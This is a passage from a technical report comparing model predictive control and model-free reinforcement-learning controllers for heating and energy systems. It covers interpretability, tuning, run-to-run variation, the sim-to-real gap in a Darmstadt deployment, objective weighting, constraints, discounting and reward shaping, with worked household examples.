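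Even a very steep penalty cannot guarantee comfort. When Liebeskind and colleagues made the penalty large enough to act as a hard constraint, their MPC controller used 6.8% more energy and reduced comfort violations by a third, compared with a penalty weight of 2. Violations still totalled about 4 degree-hours per two-week test. Some tests began with the house already outside the comfort limits, and the house had no cooling.

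### Long horizons

MPC often acts on predicted events, which can make it look faulty. *Hierarchical Causal Abduction* (Naagarajan, Wagner and Streif, 2026) gives the example of a greenhouse at 22 °C with an upper limit of 25 °C. The controller starts cooling because sunshine would otherwise bring the greenhouse to 28 °C three steps later. An operator who sees only the current temperature can't know this. With a 24-hour horizon, the controller may be acting on an event predicted for most of a day later.

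A short horizon can make the controller heat too little before the expensive period. Designers often assign no value to the final state, including any heat left in the house when the plan ends. If the example controller planned only half an hour ahead, its plan at 16:45 would include just the first 15 minutes of the expensive period. It would start heating at 16:45, and the house would be only a quarter of a degree warmer by 17:00. The engineer would have to notice that the horizon was too short, because the model, weight and limits would all be correct.

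### On-off choices and multiple solutions

The preheating formula gives gradual responses because the heat pump can run at any power, but real equipment often can't. Parisio describes generators that are either on or off, heat pumps that cannot heat and cool at once, and minimum running times. Most of the optimisation methods in that review therefore mix continuous quantities with yes-or-no decisions.

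When a controller makes yes-or-no decisions, a small change in its objective can cause a large change in its plan. Suppose the heat pump in the example house could preheat either by a full degree or not at all. A full degree has a net benefit of 0.317 − w dollars, so the controller would preheat fully at w = $0.31 and not at all at w = $0.32. With continuous control, the same change in w would reduce the preheat by less than 0.02 °C. Shadow prices are not much help here, because they describe the effects of small adjustments and the controller is choosing between two very different plans.

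In a convex problem, a solver that keeps improving its plan eventually reaches the best one, but in a non-convex problem it may stop at a plan that no small change can improve, even though a very different plan would have a lower cost. Reiter and colleagues note that solvers using derivatives generally find only these local solutions, so they need a good starting guess. Two controllers with the same model, cost and limits could therefore act differently in the same situation.

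Solvers can also run out of time before finding the best plan. Liebeskind and colleagues stopped theirs after two seconds per attempt, or once its plan was within 1% of the best possible cost, and their MPC results varied slightly from run to run. To reproduce such a decision exactly, an engineer would need to know what data the solver used, where it started and when it stopped.

### Modelling and tuning effort

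Someone has to build the readable model and keep it accurate. Zhang and colleagues list the difficulty of model design among the reasons for MPC's limited commercial use. Blum and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that modelling could account for 70% of a project's cost. In their own project, modelling took about a third of the effort, and collecting data and installing sensors took almost as much. In the Indiana house, Mulayim and colleagues spent about twice as long fitting the models as tuning the controller.

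These research projects may not be typical. *Why has advanced commercial HVAC control not yet achieved its promise?* (2024) describes recent field demonstrations as "bespoke undertakings" and says researchers have given too little attention to deployment costs.

Tuning can be difficult even with a good model. In *Tuning of multivariable model predictive controllers through expert bandit feedback*, Ira, Manzie and colleagues (2020) worked on the air system of a diesel engine. They note that in some industrial applications nobody has a formula for the right trade-off, so engineers adjust the controller by hand until they like its behaviour, which takes longer as the system becomes more complex. The final weights reflect the engineers' judgements but don't record the reasons for them.

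In manufacturing, simplified models often miss important behaviour, and engineers frequently add conservative safety margins to handle uncertainty, according to *Generative Model Predictive Control in Manufacturing Processes* (2025). If nobody documents a margin, a later engineer may wonder why the controller never uses the full range it appears to have.

### Neural-network models

Engineers can reduce the modelling work by learning the model from operating data. Zhang and colleagues review MPC controllers that use neural networks or large collections of decision trees to predict temperatures and energy use. Engineers can still read the cost function and limits, but a wrong prediction becomes harder to correct.

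In the table of faults, an engineer who saw a planned temperature of 20.8 °C and a measured temperature of 20.4 °C could check the heat capacity. If the controller's model is a neural network, it usually has no single number for heat capacity. The engineer can still see that the prediction was wrong, but may have to collect more data and retrain the whole model to correct it.

Some researchers restrict the network's structure to keep the optimisation problem closer to convex. This makes the best plan easier to find but doesn't make the network easier to read.

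### Explicit MPC

For some MPC problems, engineers can calculate every answer in advance. If the model is linear, the limits are linear and the cost is a suitable quadratic function, the result is a table called explicit MPC. Karg and Lucia (2018), in *Efficient Representation and Approximation of Model Predictive Control Laws via Deep Learning*, describe how it works. The table divides the possible states into regions, and each region has its own formula,

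u = Kx + g

where x is the state, u is the action, and K and g are fixed numbers. The controller finds the region that contains the current state and applies the formula, without running a solver.

This turns an optimiser into a set of exact if-then rules, but the number of rules is a problem. Regions differ in which constraints are active, and the possible combinations multiply with every step of the horizon. In the example house, the heating at each hour can be off, at full power or somewhere in between. Over eight hours that makes 3⁸, or 6,561, combinations before counting the temperature limits, though many of them would never occur.

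*Embedded Model Predictive Controller on Low-Cost Low-End Microcontroller for Electrical Drives* (2021) reports 13 regions for a two-step horizon and 59 for a three-step one. With longer horizons, the table no longer fitted in the microcontroller's memory. In *Parallel Explicit Model Predictive Control* (2019), whose example is a system of vehicles, springs and dampers, the number of regions in the standard method "explode[s] quickly" with ten or more steps or more than three vehicles. Researchers have found faster ways to calculate the tables, but *Explicit MPC for the constrained zonotope case with low-rank matrix updates* (Mihai, Stoican and colleagues, 2025) still describes the computation as growing exponentially with the horizon and the size of the system.

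An engineer can read any one row of such a table, but not thousands of them. Karg and Lucia also prove that a common type of neural network can represent the whole table exactly. An MPC controller's responses can therefore be as complicated as those of a neural-network policy. MPC is easier to understand mainly because all its responses follow from a model, a cost function and a list of limits that may fit on a page.

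### Explaining individual decisions

Most operators will not want to read KKT multipliers. Naagarajan and colleagues developed a method that turns them into ordinary sentences. It identifies the active limits and solves the problem again to test whether they caused the action. It also uses a diagram of the plant's physical relationships and patterns from past data. A language model then writes the explanation.

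In one example, a greenhouse controller turns on the heating at 05:30. A general-purpose explanation method called LIME attributes this to low temperatures indoors and outdoors. The new method's explanation is that the greenhouse would otherwise cool to 17.5 °C by 10:30, below its limit of 18 °C. The second explanation is more useful because the operator can check both the forecast and the limit.

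The overall results were modest. The greenhouse explanations scored 0.478 out of 1 for agreement with human-written reference answers, compared with 0.311 for LIME. Explanations for a building's heating and cooling scored 0.394. Naagarajan and colleagues report that a few days of calibration for a particular application can raise the score to about 0.88. Experts rated their trust in the explanations at 3.21 out of 5 and often disagreed about how clear or accurate an explanation was.

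Shadow prices are also incomplete explanations. If the designer has replaced a limit with a penalty, that limit may have no multiplier of its own, so the method has to solve the problem again. In non-convex problems, the largest multiplier does not necessarily identify the main cause.

Solving the problem again is more dependable because it tests the controller itself. To check whether the example house starts heating at 16:14 because of the price, an engineer can move the start of the expensive period to 18:00 and run the optimiser again. If the price is the reason, heating will start an hour later, at 17:14.

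## Why is a model-free reinforcement-learning controller harder to read and correct?

An engineer can test an MPC controller by solving its optimisation problem again, but cannot do this with a model-free RL policy because its optimisation finished before it was installed. The equivalent test is often to train a new policy and see what it does.

### Q-learning

Q-learning is an old method and simple enough to follow by hand. The controller keeps a table with an entry Q(s, a) for every state s and action a. Each entry estimates the total future reward from taking that action in that state and choosing well afterwards. After every step, the algorithm corrects one entry:

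Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · [r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the entry moves, and γ is the discount factor. Banker and Mesbah (2025), in *Model-free Reinforcement Learning for Model-based Control*, give the condition that the finished table should meet, called the Bellman optimality equation:

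Q*(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[max Q*(s′, a′)]

where E is the average over everything that varies by chance. Only the optimal values satisfy it.

Suppose it is 16:00 and the example house is at 20 °C. The controller can either heat at full power for an hour, which takes the house to 21 °C, or hold it at 20 °C. After 17:00, when electricity costs $0.30 per kWh instead of $0.10, the warmer house can cool back to 20 °C with the heating off, while a house already at 20 °C needs heat to stay there. The comfort weight w is $0.20 per degree-hour. For simplicity, γ is 1, rewards count only until 18:00, and a warmer house leaks no extra heat.

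Preheating at full power costs 33 cents of electricity and 20 cents of discomfort, and the next hour is free, so its value is −$0.53. Holding costs 17 cents in the first hour and 50 cents in the second, so its value is −$0.67. Preheating is better by 13 cents.

The algorithm has to learn these values by trial. All entries start at zero, and α is 0.5. On the first day, it tries holding and receives −$0.17 for the first hour, which moves the 16:00 entry to −$0.08. An hour later, the high price moves the 17:00 entry to −$0.25. The high price affects the 16:00 entry only on the second day, when that entry falls to −$0.25. After many more days, it approaches −$0.67.

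Information about a cost therefore travels backwards one step at a time, which is a problem for heating. *ADAPT*, a 2026 paper on building control, points out that heat stored where sensors don't measure it delays the effects of actions, and that standard algorithms of this kind handle the delay only implicitly. The paper is mainly about a learned building model meant to handle it better.

A table is practical only when there are few states, so real controllers usually replace it with a neural network that estimates Q from the observations. Kungurtsev, Naibei and colleagues (2026), in *Mission-Aligned Learning-Informed Control of Autonomous Systems*, note that theory guarantees each policy update improves performance with a table, but that this guarantee is difficult to establish with a network.

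### Proximal policy optimisation

Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly instead of deriving it from a table of values. A common one is proximal policy optimisation (PPO). Weigold (2025), in *Optimized Control of Cross-Linked Energy systems by Means of Reinforcement Learning*, outlines its training loop for energy systems. The software runs the current policy and records what happens, calculates the discounted returns, shuffles the records into small batches, and updates the network's parameters to increase an objective. The standard objective is the average over the batch of

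min( ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

The ratio ρ is the new policy's probability of taking the recorded action divided by the old policy's probability. The advantage A measures how much better the action turned out than the policy's average result from that state. A second network, the critic, usually estimates that average. The clip function limits ρ to the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε, where ε is often 0.2.

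In the example house, an untrained policy might choose full power at 16:00 half the time. The policy's average value is then −$0.60, so full power has an advantage of about 7 cents and the update makes it more likely. Once its probability reaches 60%, 1.2 times the old value, raising it further no longer improves the objective. The next batches can raise it to 72%, then 86%, then close to 100%. These small steps keep one misleading batch from ruining the policy.

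Engineers then install the policy network and can leave out the critic. The installed program strongly favours full power at 16:00, but it doesn't contain the 13-cent difference that made full power the better choice.

### What remains after training

The Q-table for the house is easy to read, but it doesn't show the objective. A value of −$0.53 could consist of 33 cents of electricity and 20 cents of discomfort, or 43 cents and 10 cents in a house with a worse heat pump. The −$0.67 combines two electricity prices, the heat loss of the walls and the efficiency of the heat pump. If the peak price fell to $0.20, holding would be worth −$0.50 and would become the better choice. The table doesn't store the price separately, so the engineer would have to recalculate every entry that depends on it.

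The system's dynamics and the objective are therefore mixed together even without a neural network. A network adds a further difficulty because the same parameters determine the action in many states. Even a small network, with ten inputs, two hidden layers of 64 units and three outputs, has 5,059 parameters. None of them is the heat capacity or the comfort weight, and changing one to fix the heating on a cold afternoon may also change it on a mild morning. The parameters also depend on the training conditions, including the simulated weather and any mistakes in the simulator.

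A model-free RL controller is harder to read and correct because it stores what it learns in a general-purpose network. Learning from trial and reward doesn't make a controller opaque by itself, since model-free RL could also be used to tune the separate model, cost and constraints of an MPC-type controller, as Banker and Mesbah propose.

### Correcting one behaviour

If the occupants find the house too warm at five o'clock, an engineer using MPC raises w. With a learned policy, the engineer changes the reward or the training data, retrains, checks that the fault has gone, and then retests the rest of the policy's behaviour, because any parameter may have changed. Starting from the old policy can shorten the training but not the testing. However, a policy that receives the electricity price as an input and has trained on many tariffs may handle a new tariff without retraining.

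A new objective may also need new hyperparameters, the settings that engineers choose before training, such as the learning rate and network size. In an automated parking example from *Continual Reinforcement Learning for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025), settings that worked for perpendicular and diagonal parking failed for parallel parking, even after the researchers adjusted the reward. PPO needed different learning rates, more stored experience, larger batches and longer training to do about as well.

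Searching for good settings can take a lot of computing. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (Omi, Bae and colleagues, 2026) compared ten algorithms on 114 datasets, using nearly a million GPU-hours. Careful tuning often changed which algorithm looked best. The policies learned from fixed datasets, mostly from games and simulated robots, so the effect may differ in size for a heating policy trained in a simulator. The study also found default settings that work well across tasks, which should reduce the computing needed for later searches.

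### Variation between training runs

Training starts from random parameters and tries random actions, both determined by a number called the seed. In *GzDRL* (2026), which presents simulation software for robots, five training runs with the same seed produced identical networks. With five different seeds, no two networks matched, and the standard deviation of the final scores was about 7% of their average. A team that saves its seed and software can therefore reproduce a policy exactly. This doesn't help much when the team changes the reward, because the new run soon diverges from the old one even with the same seed.

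The differences can be much larger than 7%. Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained each algorithm 100 times per task on simulated robots. On one task, swinging a pendulum upright, about 30% of the PPO runs failed. They also measured the gap between the 5th and 95th percentile runs as a share of the possible range of scores. Near the end of training, on 21 tasks that all the algorithms could learn to some extent, the average gap was 33% for PPO and 25% for soft actor-critic, another model-free method. It was 11% for TD-MPC, which learns a model and plans with it, and 17% for its successor, TD-MPC2. Heating is a different problem, but one successful training run is weak evidence that the next will succeed.

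Policies with similar scores can also behave differently. Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026) warn in *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* that this makes debugging and safety validation unreliable. If a fault disappears after an engineer changes the reward and retrains, the cause may be the new reward or chance variation between training runs. The engineer has to train several policies with each reward to find out.

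Their remedy is to train two value estimates side by side and keep the policy more random wherever the two disagree. This stops separate runs from settling early on different behaviours. On 18 simulated control tasks, the method reduced the differences between policies by up to a factor of about 100 and roughly halved the variance of their scores, but it slowed learning somewhat. It makes retraining more predictable, but the resulting network is no easier to read.

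Another approach is to accept the variation and choose among the results. *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026) describes training several policies in a digital twin, a simulator matched to a particular data centre, and picking the one that does best on scenarios left out of training. This avoids installing a policy from an unlucky training run. But if all the scenarios come from the same simulator, they share its errors.

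### The simulation-to-reality gap

A policy often performs worse on real equipment than in the simulator it was trained in. *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (2026) divides the mismatch into four kinds, all of which can occur in a heating system. In an observation gap, for example, a real thermometer reads too high. In an action gap, a valve opens less than the controller commanded. In a transition gap, the building warms more slowly than the simulated one. In a reward gap, the reward formula used in training omits something the occupants care about.

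A simulator that starts out accurate can also become outdated. *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (2026) describes particle accelerators that drift because of temperature changes, radiation damage and mechanical settling, while their simulators stay the same. Simulators of boilers and heat pumps can become outdated in a similar way, because the equipment loses efficiency as it ages.

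MPC can have the same model errors, but they are easier to fix. A corrected heat capacity takes effect in the next plan, whereas with a learned policy the engineer has to correct the simulator and then retrain the policy.

A model-free policy is also harder to predict in unfamiliar weather. At −10 °C outdoors, the house equation gives a heating requirement of 30/4, or 7.5 kW, even if the house has never been that cold. A policy trained only at 0 °C has no such equation, so its output at −10 °C depends on how the network extrapolates. An explicit model can help even if it isn't very accurate. During the Indiana trial, the model-based RL controller learned a negative value for the heat gained from sunshine, which is physically impossible. According to *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, the structure of the thermal model still prevented erratic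 behaviour. The wrong parameter was also easy to recognise because it had a physical meaning.

One remedy is domain randomisation, which varies the simulated conditions widely during training so that the policy has to work across many possible systems instead of fitting one. *Generalizing HVAC Control With Domain Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines this with a network with memory, so that the policy can infer a building's hidden thermal properties from its recent behaviour. This may improve performance in unfamiliar buildings, but it makes individual decisions harder to trace, because the action depends on what the memory holds as well as the current readings.

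Training across many buildings could also reduce the modelling work. *Building2Building* (2026) reports that policies trained in one building rarely transfer to others, so each building normally needs its own digital twin. It proposes training instead on a large, varied collection of simulated buildings that resembles the target building closely enough to make a detailed twin less necessary.

### The Darmstadt heating network

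Several of these problems occurred together in a deployment at the Technical University of Darmstadt in Germany. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) analyses a policy that controlled the high-temperature heating network of a research factory. Two combined heat and power (CHP) units burn gas to produce heat and electricity, and a condensing boiler produces heat alone. The controller can charge or discharge one storage tank. A second tank is a passive buffer between the heat producers and consumers. The target temperature is 70 °C when the factory is in production mode and 55 °C in building mode.

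Every 180 seconds, the policy chose one of three options for each of four devices. Each CHP unit and the boiler could be off or run at one of two temperature setpoints, and the storage tank could charge, discharge or stay idle, which gave 81 combinations. The team derived these options from the existing rules, which made operation more stable but left less room for optimisation. The software blocked any choice that would stop a CHP unit within three hours of starting it. Device-level control stayed in place, and the existing rules took over whenever the buffer tank left its temperature limits.

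The policy observed the tank temperatures, heat and electricity demand, energy prices, the factory's operating mode, the state of each device and how long the CHP units had been running. It received no forecasts.

The reward was a weighted sum of costs. Electricity, gas and maintenance were measured in money. The team also included costs for temperature deviations, switching devices on, short CHP run times and the early end of a training episode. They weighted these relative to the monetary costs, using the rule-based strategy as a reference.

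PPO trained the policy on simulated weeks. *Framework for the Development and Sim2Real Transfer of Control Strategies*, by Lademann, Clement and colleagues, describes an earlier simulation of the network that underestimated electricity use by 13.3% and gas use by 11.6% over 24 hours. The calibrated simulator used for the policy had errors of 6% for electricity and 5% for gas over two days. However, calibration left several of its parameters at the edges of their permitted ranges, which suggests that the model or the measurements still had faults. Errors at different times can also cancel out in the two-day totals.

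The simulated comparison covered 90 days and the real one three days.

| Measure | Rules, simulation | RL, simulation | Rules, real plant | RL, real plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cost (cents per kWh) | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Shortfall below target temperature (°C) | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Energy efficiency (%) | 69.7 | 72.1 | 74.7 | 72.4 |
| CHP run time (hours, longer is better) | 15.6 | 4.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 |
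| CO₂ emissions (g per kWh) | 266.2 | 242.3 | 279.6 | 275.8 |
| Total reward (higher is better) | −1,839 | −1,345 | −95 | −297 |

In simulation, the policy cost 18% less to run than the rules and kept slightly closer to the target temperature. On the real plant, it cost about 4% more and its temperature shortfall was three times as large. The real tests were short and began with different tank temperatures, so the small differences in cost and emissions may not mean much, but the temperature result is harder to dismiss. The CHP run time did not get worse. It was far shorter than under the rules in simulation but almost equal on the plant.

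The policy behaved similarly in both settings. It used the storage tank constantly, switching frequently between charging and discharging, and never ran the second CHP unit. The constant use of the tank helped steady the network, but the policy did not take advantage of volatile electricity prices, even though prices were among its inputs and energy costs were in its reward.

Lademann, Vincent and colleagues offer three connected explanations: without forecasts, the policy could not easily anticipate good times to generate electricity; the reward weights and the delay before savings appeared may not have encouraged long-term cost reduction; and the discount factor gave too little weight to future rewards. The effect of discounting can be very strong when decisions are frequent. A day has 480 steps of 180 seconds, so a euro saved a day later would count for less than one cent with γ = 0.99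 and about 62 cents with γ = 0.999.

These explanations are plausible, but nobody can confirm them by looking inside the network. An engineer with an MPC controller could add a forecast, change a weight or lengthen the horizon, one at a time, and solve the same day again. Testing every combination of three possible fixes to the RL policy would mean training eight versions. With five seeds each, to allow for variation between runs, this would take 40 training runs, before any new hyperparameter searches. MPC would also struggle to plan around prices it could not predict, but with RL it is harder to find out how much each cause contributed.

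Lademann, Vincent and colleagues argue that operators may be less willing to accept a controller that runs the plant very differently from the rules they know, even if it performs well. Explaining single actions might not be enough to reassure them. This concern is reasonable, but the trial didn't measure operators' attitudes. Stobert, who analysed a learned controller for an industrial cooling system, also thinks the lack of interpretability limits practical adoption.

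### Arguments for using a policy that nobody can read

Many of these difficulties are well known. In 2021, Dulac-Arnold and colleagues published a general list of challenges for real-world RL, when most building and energy studies were done only in simulation. Most still are, but there are now more real deployments, and some have gone better than the one in Darmstadt, so a large simulation-to-reality gap is not inevitable. Manjavacas and colleagues, for example, trained a policy in a digital twin and installed it in an occupied house without further training. During part of a heating season, it adjusted the heat pump's water temperature and the floor valves while keeping the rooms within their comfort limits.

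Running without a solver is an advantage on cheap hardware, or when decisions are too frequent or too complicated for a solver to compute in time. It matters less in a house like the simulated one in Brussels, where the MPC controller had plenty of time to plan.

Zebenholzer (2025), in *Optimal Energy Scheduling for Battery and Hydrogen Storage*, reports that an RL controller using only current measurements performed comparably to MPC. The lack of forecasts at Darmstadt may therefore matter more in some systems than in others.

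A stronger argument for RL is that it can handle dynamics that are difficult to put into an optimiser. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues cite a chemical reactor whose behaviour changed over time. Conventional PID control failed to keep the concentration at its setpoint, while RL agents tracked the setpoint quickly and accurately. That comparison was with PID, not MPC. Training in a simulator still requires a model, but the model can include abrupt switching and detailed local control logic that an MPC solver might not be able to use.

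Finally, engineers can test a policy extensively without understanding its parameters. Simulated tests take few resources and can include cold spells and equipment failures that would be unsafe to create in a real system. Kungurtsev and colleagues object that rare but catastrophic failures are difficult to quantify from experience because examples are so few. Even if a policy runs for n independent days without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/n per day. After 90 days, that is roughly one failure a month. Ten simulated years reduce the bound to about one failure every three years, but only if the simulated days are a fair sample of real ones.

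These results also apply only to the network that the engineers tested. If they retrain it, they have to start testing again from the beginning. Repeating ten simulated years may take only computing time, but repeating a trial on the real plant takes as long as the first trial did.

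## How easily can objectives be stated and changed in each?

Model-free RL accepts a wider range of objectives than MPC, but an MPC controller is usually easier to change once it is running. With rule-based control, engineers have to translate every goal into thresholds and schedules themselves.

### Stating an objective

Suppose the neighbours of the example house complain about noise from the heat pump. To include this in an RL reward, engineers need only a program that produces a number after each step. The program could run a detailed acoustic simulation, or deduct a dollar whenever the noise at the neighbours' window passes 40 decibels. It could also deduct an amount at the end of each month based on the loudest night. The learning algorithm can use any of these, although it learns more slowly when the penalty is delayed.

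The MPC controller can't use such a score directly. Its model predicts only indoor temperature, so an engineer first has to add an equation for noise. A solver that relies on derivatives also can't handle a charge that jumps from nothing to a dollar at 40 decibels. The engineer can smooth out the jump, or add a yes-or-no variable at every time step, which slows the search.

Reiter and colleagues describe an alternative called sampling-based MPC. In its simplest form, the controller tries many random action sequences in a simulator, scores each one, and applies the first action of the best sequence. The scoring function can be discontinuous. However, limits on the state have to be turned into penalties or used to reject samples. The number of samples needed also grows steeply with the horizon and the number of actuators, so the method suits a single heat pump better than a building with hundreds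 of valves.

RL is limited to objectives whose score can be calculated during training. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings* (2026) used a simple temperature penalty because a richer comfort index needs humidity and air speed data, which its testbed didn't provide.

A one-line rule can reduce the noise by limiting the heat pump to half power after 22:00. Like the preheating rule, it doesn't include the trade-off behind it.

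### Weighted sums

Most controllers with several objectives add them together. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings* gives a typical reward for a home with eight zones:

r = −ω · λE · P − (1 − ω) · λT · Σ c(Ti)

Here P is the power used for heating and cooling, c(Ti) is how many degrees zone i's temperature is outside the range 20 to 26 °C, λE and λT are scaling constants, and ω is a weight between 0 and 1.

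The balance between energy and comfort depends on the scaling constants as well as ω, so setting ω to 0.5 doesn't by itself make them equally important. One degree of violation counts as much as (1 − ω)λT / (ωλE) units of power. Equal changes in ω also have unequal effects on this ratio. If both constants are 1, raising ω from 0.50 to 0.55 lowers the ratio from 1 to 0.82, while raising it from 0.90 to 0.95 cuts the ratio by more than half, from 0.11 to 0.05.

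Comfort and wear, unlike energy, don't come with a price. Lademann and colleagues point out that security of supply and system wear can't be expressed directly in money. An owner could estimate the cost of wear by dividing the price of a $6,000 heat pump by an expected 100,000 starts, which gives 6 cents per start, but this assumes that running hours cause no wear. Comfort is even harder to price because occupants may value it differently. If one would pay 50 cents to avoid a degree-hour of discomfort and another would pay nothing, no calculation can determine whose valuation should count.

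The published weights in an objective can be hard to interpret. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, lists a controller with weights of 30 for operating costs, 200 for overloaded lines, 20 for distance from the grid's reference layout and 3 for spare line capacity. A reader can't tell which term dominates without knowing the usual size of each.

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, suggest expressing the value of every outcome in money, based on what people would pay for it. They note that this is more feasible than it sounds. The US Department of Transportation, for example, valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. Such prices still involve judgement, but other people can see and dispute it.

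It can also help to show people the results of different weights. *Multiobjective Model Predictive Control for Residential Demand Response Management Under Uncertainty* (2026) calculates a Pareto front for household electricity use. This is the set of plans that cannot reduce cost without increasing dissatisfaction, or the reverse. For preheating in the example house, part of the front looks like this:

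| Preheat (°C) | Saving per day (cents) | Discomfort per day (degree-hours) | Comfort weight that produces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 8 | 0.06 | $0.65 |
| 0.50 | 16 | 0.25 | $0.32 |
| 0.75 | 24 | 0.56 | $0.21 |
| 1.00 | 32 | 1.00 | $0.15 |

Each extra quarter-degree saves about 8 cents, but the last causes seven times as much discomfort as the first. Most people would find it easier to choose a row than a weight.

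A weighted sum of objectives cannot select some reasonable compromises, whatever the weights. Suppose plan A costs $1 and causes 10 degree-hours of discomfort, plan B costs $6 and causes 6 degree-hours, and plan C costs $10 and causes 1. B beats A only if avoiding a degree-hour is worth more than $1.25, and beats C only if it is worth less than $0.80, so no weight selects B. *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* (De las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the known limitations of linear weights.

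### Constraints instead of weights

An engineer who wants plan B can ask for the cheapest plan with no more than 7 degree-hours of discomfort. MPC can include this as a hard constraint. The usual RL version is a constrained Markov decision process. A Markov decision process is the standard description of an RL problem, in which the current state and action determine the probabilities of what happens next. The constrained kind adds a budget:

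maximise Jr = E[Σ γ^k · r(k)]

subject to Jc = E[Σ γ^k · c(k)] ≤ b

where r(k) is the reward at step k, c(k) is the discomfort and b is the budget. Liebeskind and colleagues solve this with a Lagrange multiplier λ, which combines the two lines into

L = Jr − λ · (Jc − b)

The algorithm trains the policy to increase L. It raises λ when discomfort exceeds the budget and lowers it, but never below zero, when discomfort is below the budget. So the algorithm learns the comfort weight λ, which ends up acting as a shadow price.

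Suppose the budget in the example house is 0.25 degree-hours a day, ignoring discounting, and λ starts at $0.20. The best policy then preheats by 0.77 °C and causes 0.59 degree-hours of discomfort. This is over budget, so λ rises until it settles at about $0.32, where the preheat is 0.5 °C.

A budget is easier to understand than a weight, but this one limits only the average. In the example with three plans, a policy could meet an average budget of 7 degree-hours by choosing plan A on two days out of three and plan C on the third. That costs an average of $4 a day, less than plan B, but leaves the occupants with 10 degree-hours of discomfort on most days. Liebeskind and colleagues note that the method constrains an expected discounted sum, not every step. Reiter and colleagues add that safe RL policies still tend to be either too cautious or liable to violate their constraints.

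In MPC, the choice between a hard constraint and a penalty may hardly matter. *Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?* (2026) tested both on simulated buildings that the designers hadn't seen. The controller with a hard constraint scored 0.01185 and the one with a penalty weight of 10,000 scored 0.01184, where lower is better. One would expect such similar scores when the penalty is well above the shadow price.

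Designers can also enforce a limit outside the learned policy. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues describe an energy system in which a low-level controller adjusted the policy's actions to keep the storage within its limits. This worked, but the policy got too little feedback about the limits during training, so the designers also added penalties to the reward.

### Discounting

The discount factor is also part of the objective, although designers often choose it to make training work. With three-minute steps like those at Darmstadt, γ = 0.99 would weight an effect one day later at 0.99^480, or about 0.8%, of an immediate one.

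A discount factor of γ = 0.99 per three-minute step rules out a lot of useful storage. Suppose a policy can buy electricity at $0.10 and store the energy without loss to avoid buying at $0.30 later. The discounted saving exceeds the purchase price only while 0.30 · 0.99^n is greater than 0.10, which means for fewer than 110 steps, or about five and a half hours. The policy would therefore not store energy at 3:00 for use at 17:00, even though its value would triple. With γ = 0.999, the limit is about 55 hours.

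With the same discount factor γ, future rewards lose weight much faster over time when the steps are shorter. An engineer who shortens the steps from an hour to three minutes has to raise γ from 0.99 to about 0.9995 to keep the objective the same.

A discount factor close to 1 makes training harder, because the algorithm has to connect actions with results thousands of steps later. Reiter and colleagues warn that with very short steps, the network's errors can exceed the difference in value between one action and another. Lademann and colleagues recommend a discount factor that covers at least the daily cycle of electricity prices and takes weekly demand into account, but add that uncertainty about the future favours immediate rewards. They think maximising the average reward per step is promising but largely unexplored. The Darmstadt team tuned the discount factor along with the other training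 settings, then judged the results by their undiscounted total. This makes sense, since discounting would value savings made a day later at only 0.8% of the same savings today, which doesn't reflect their worth to a factory.

In model predictive control, an engineer can lengthen the horizon without training anything, as long as the solver is fast enough and the forecasts cover the longer period.

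### Reward shaping

Because late rewards slow learning, designers often add extra rewards for good behaviour, which is called reward shaping. Suppose a designer encourages preheating by adding a reward of 15 cents for every hour before 17:00 in which the house is at 20.5 °C or above. With a comfort weight of $0.20, holding the house at 20.5 °C costs only about 10 cents an hour more than holding it at 20 °C, so the policy with the highest total reward would keep the house too warm all day.

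Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell found a safe way to give hints in 1999. The designer chooses a function Φ that gives every state a score, called its potential, and adds this to the reward for moving from state s to state s′:

F = γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a long run, the discounted hints add up to

[γΦ(s1) − Φ(s0)] + γ[γΦ(s2) − Φ(s1)] + γ²[γΦ(s3) − Φ(s2)] + … = −Φ(s0)

Every potential except the first cancels, so the sum of the hints over a run depends only on where the run starts. The hints therefore change every policy's return by the same amount, and the best policy without them is still the best with them. This property is called policy invariance.

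In the example house, Φ could be 50 cents for each degree above 20 °C, which is what that heat saves during the expensive hours. The policy earns about 50 cents as soon as it warms the house by a degree, and loses it when the house cools. It learns early that preheating is valuable but can't profit by keeping the house warm. In training runs that end, Φ has to be zero at the end for the bonus to cancel out. Otherwise, a policy whose runs stopped at 17:00 could finish with a warm house and keep the bonus.

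Many designers don't use this method. Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 publications on RL for self-driving cars and found reward shaping in 13. Of the eight they examined closely, none kept the hints separate from the true reward or discussed whether the hints were safe.

Energy researchers, too, reward methods as well as results. *Data-Assimilation-Assisted Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Control under Load Uncertainty* (2026) penalises a policy whenever the grid's storage is less than 40% or more than 60% full, so that it keeps some flexibility in reserve. Results from the study's hand-written controllers support this choice. Accurate information about demand wasn't enough when the controller used only present conditions, whereas one that also monitored the storage level completed all five test scenarios. But the penalty also applies when draining the storage would prevent a power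 line from tripping, so the behaviour the reward favours depends on how the designer weighted the storage penalty against the line trip. The invariance result doesn't apply here, because the penalty recurs at every step and doesn't cancel.

### Changing an objective after commissioning

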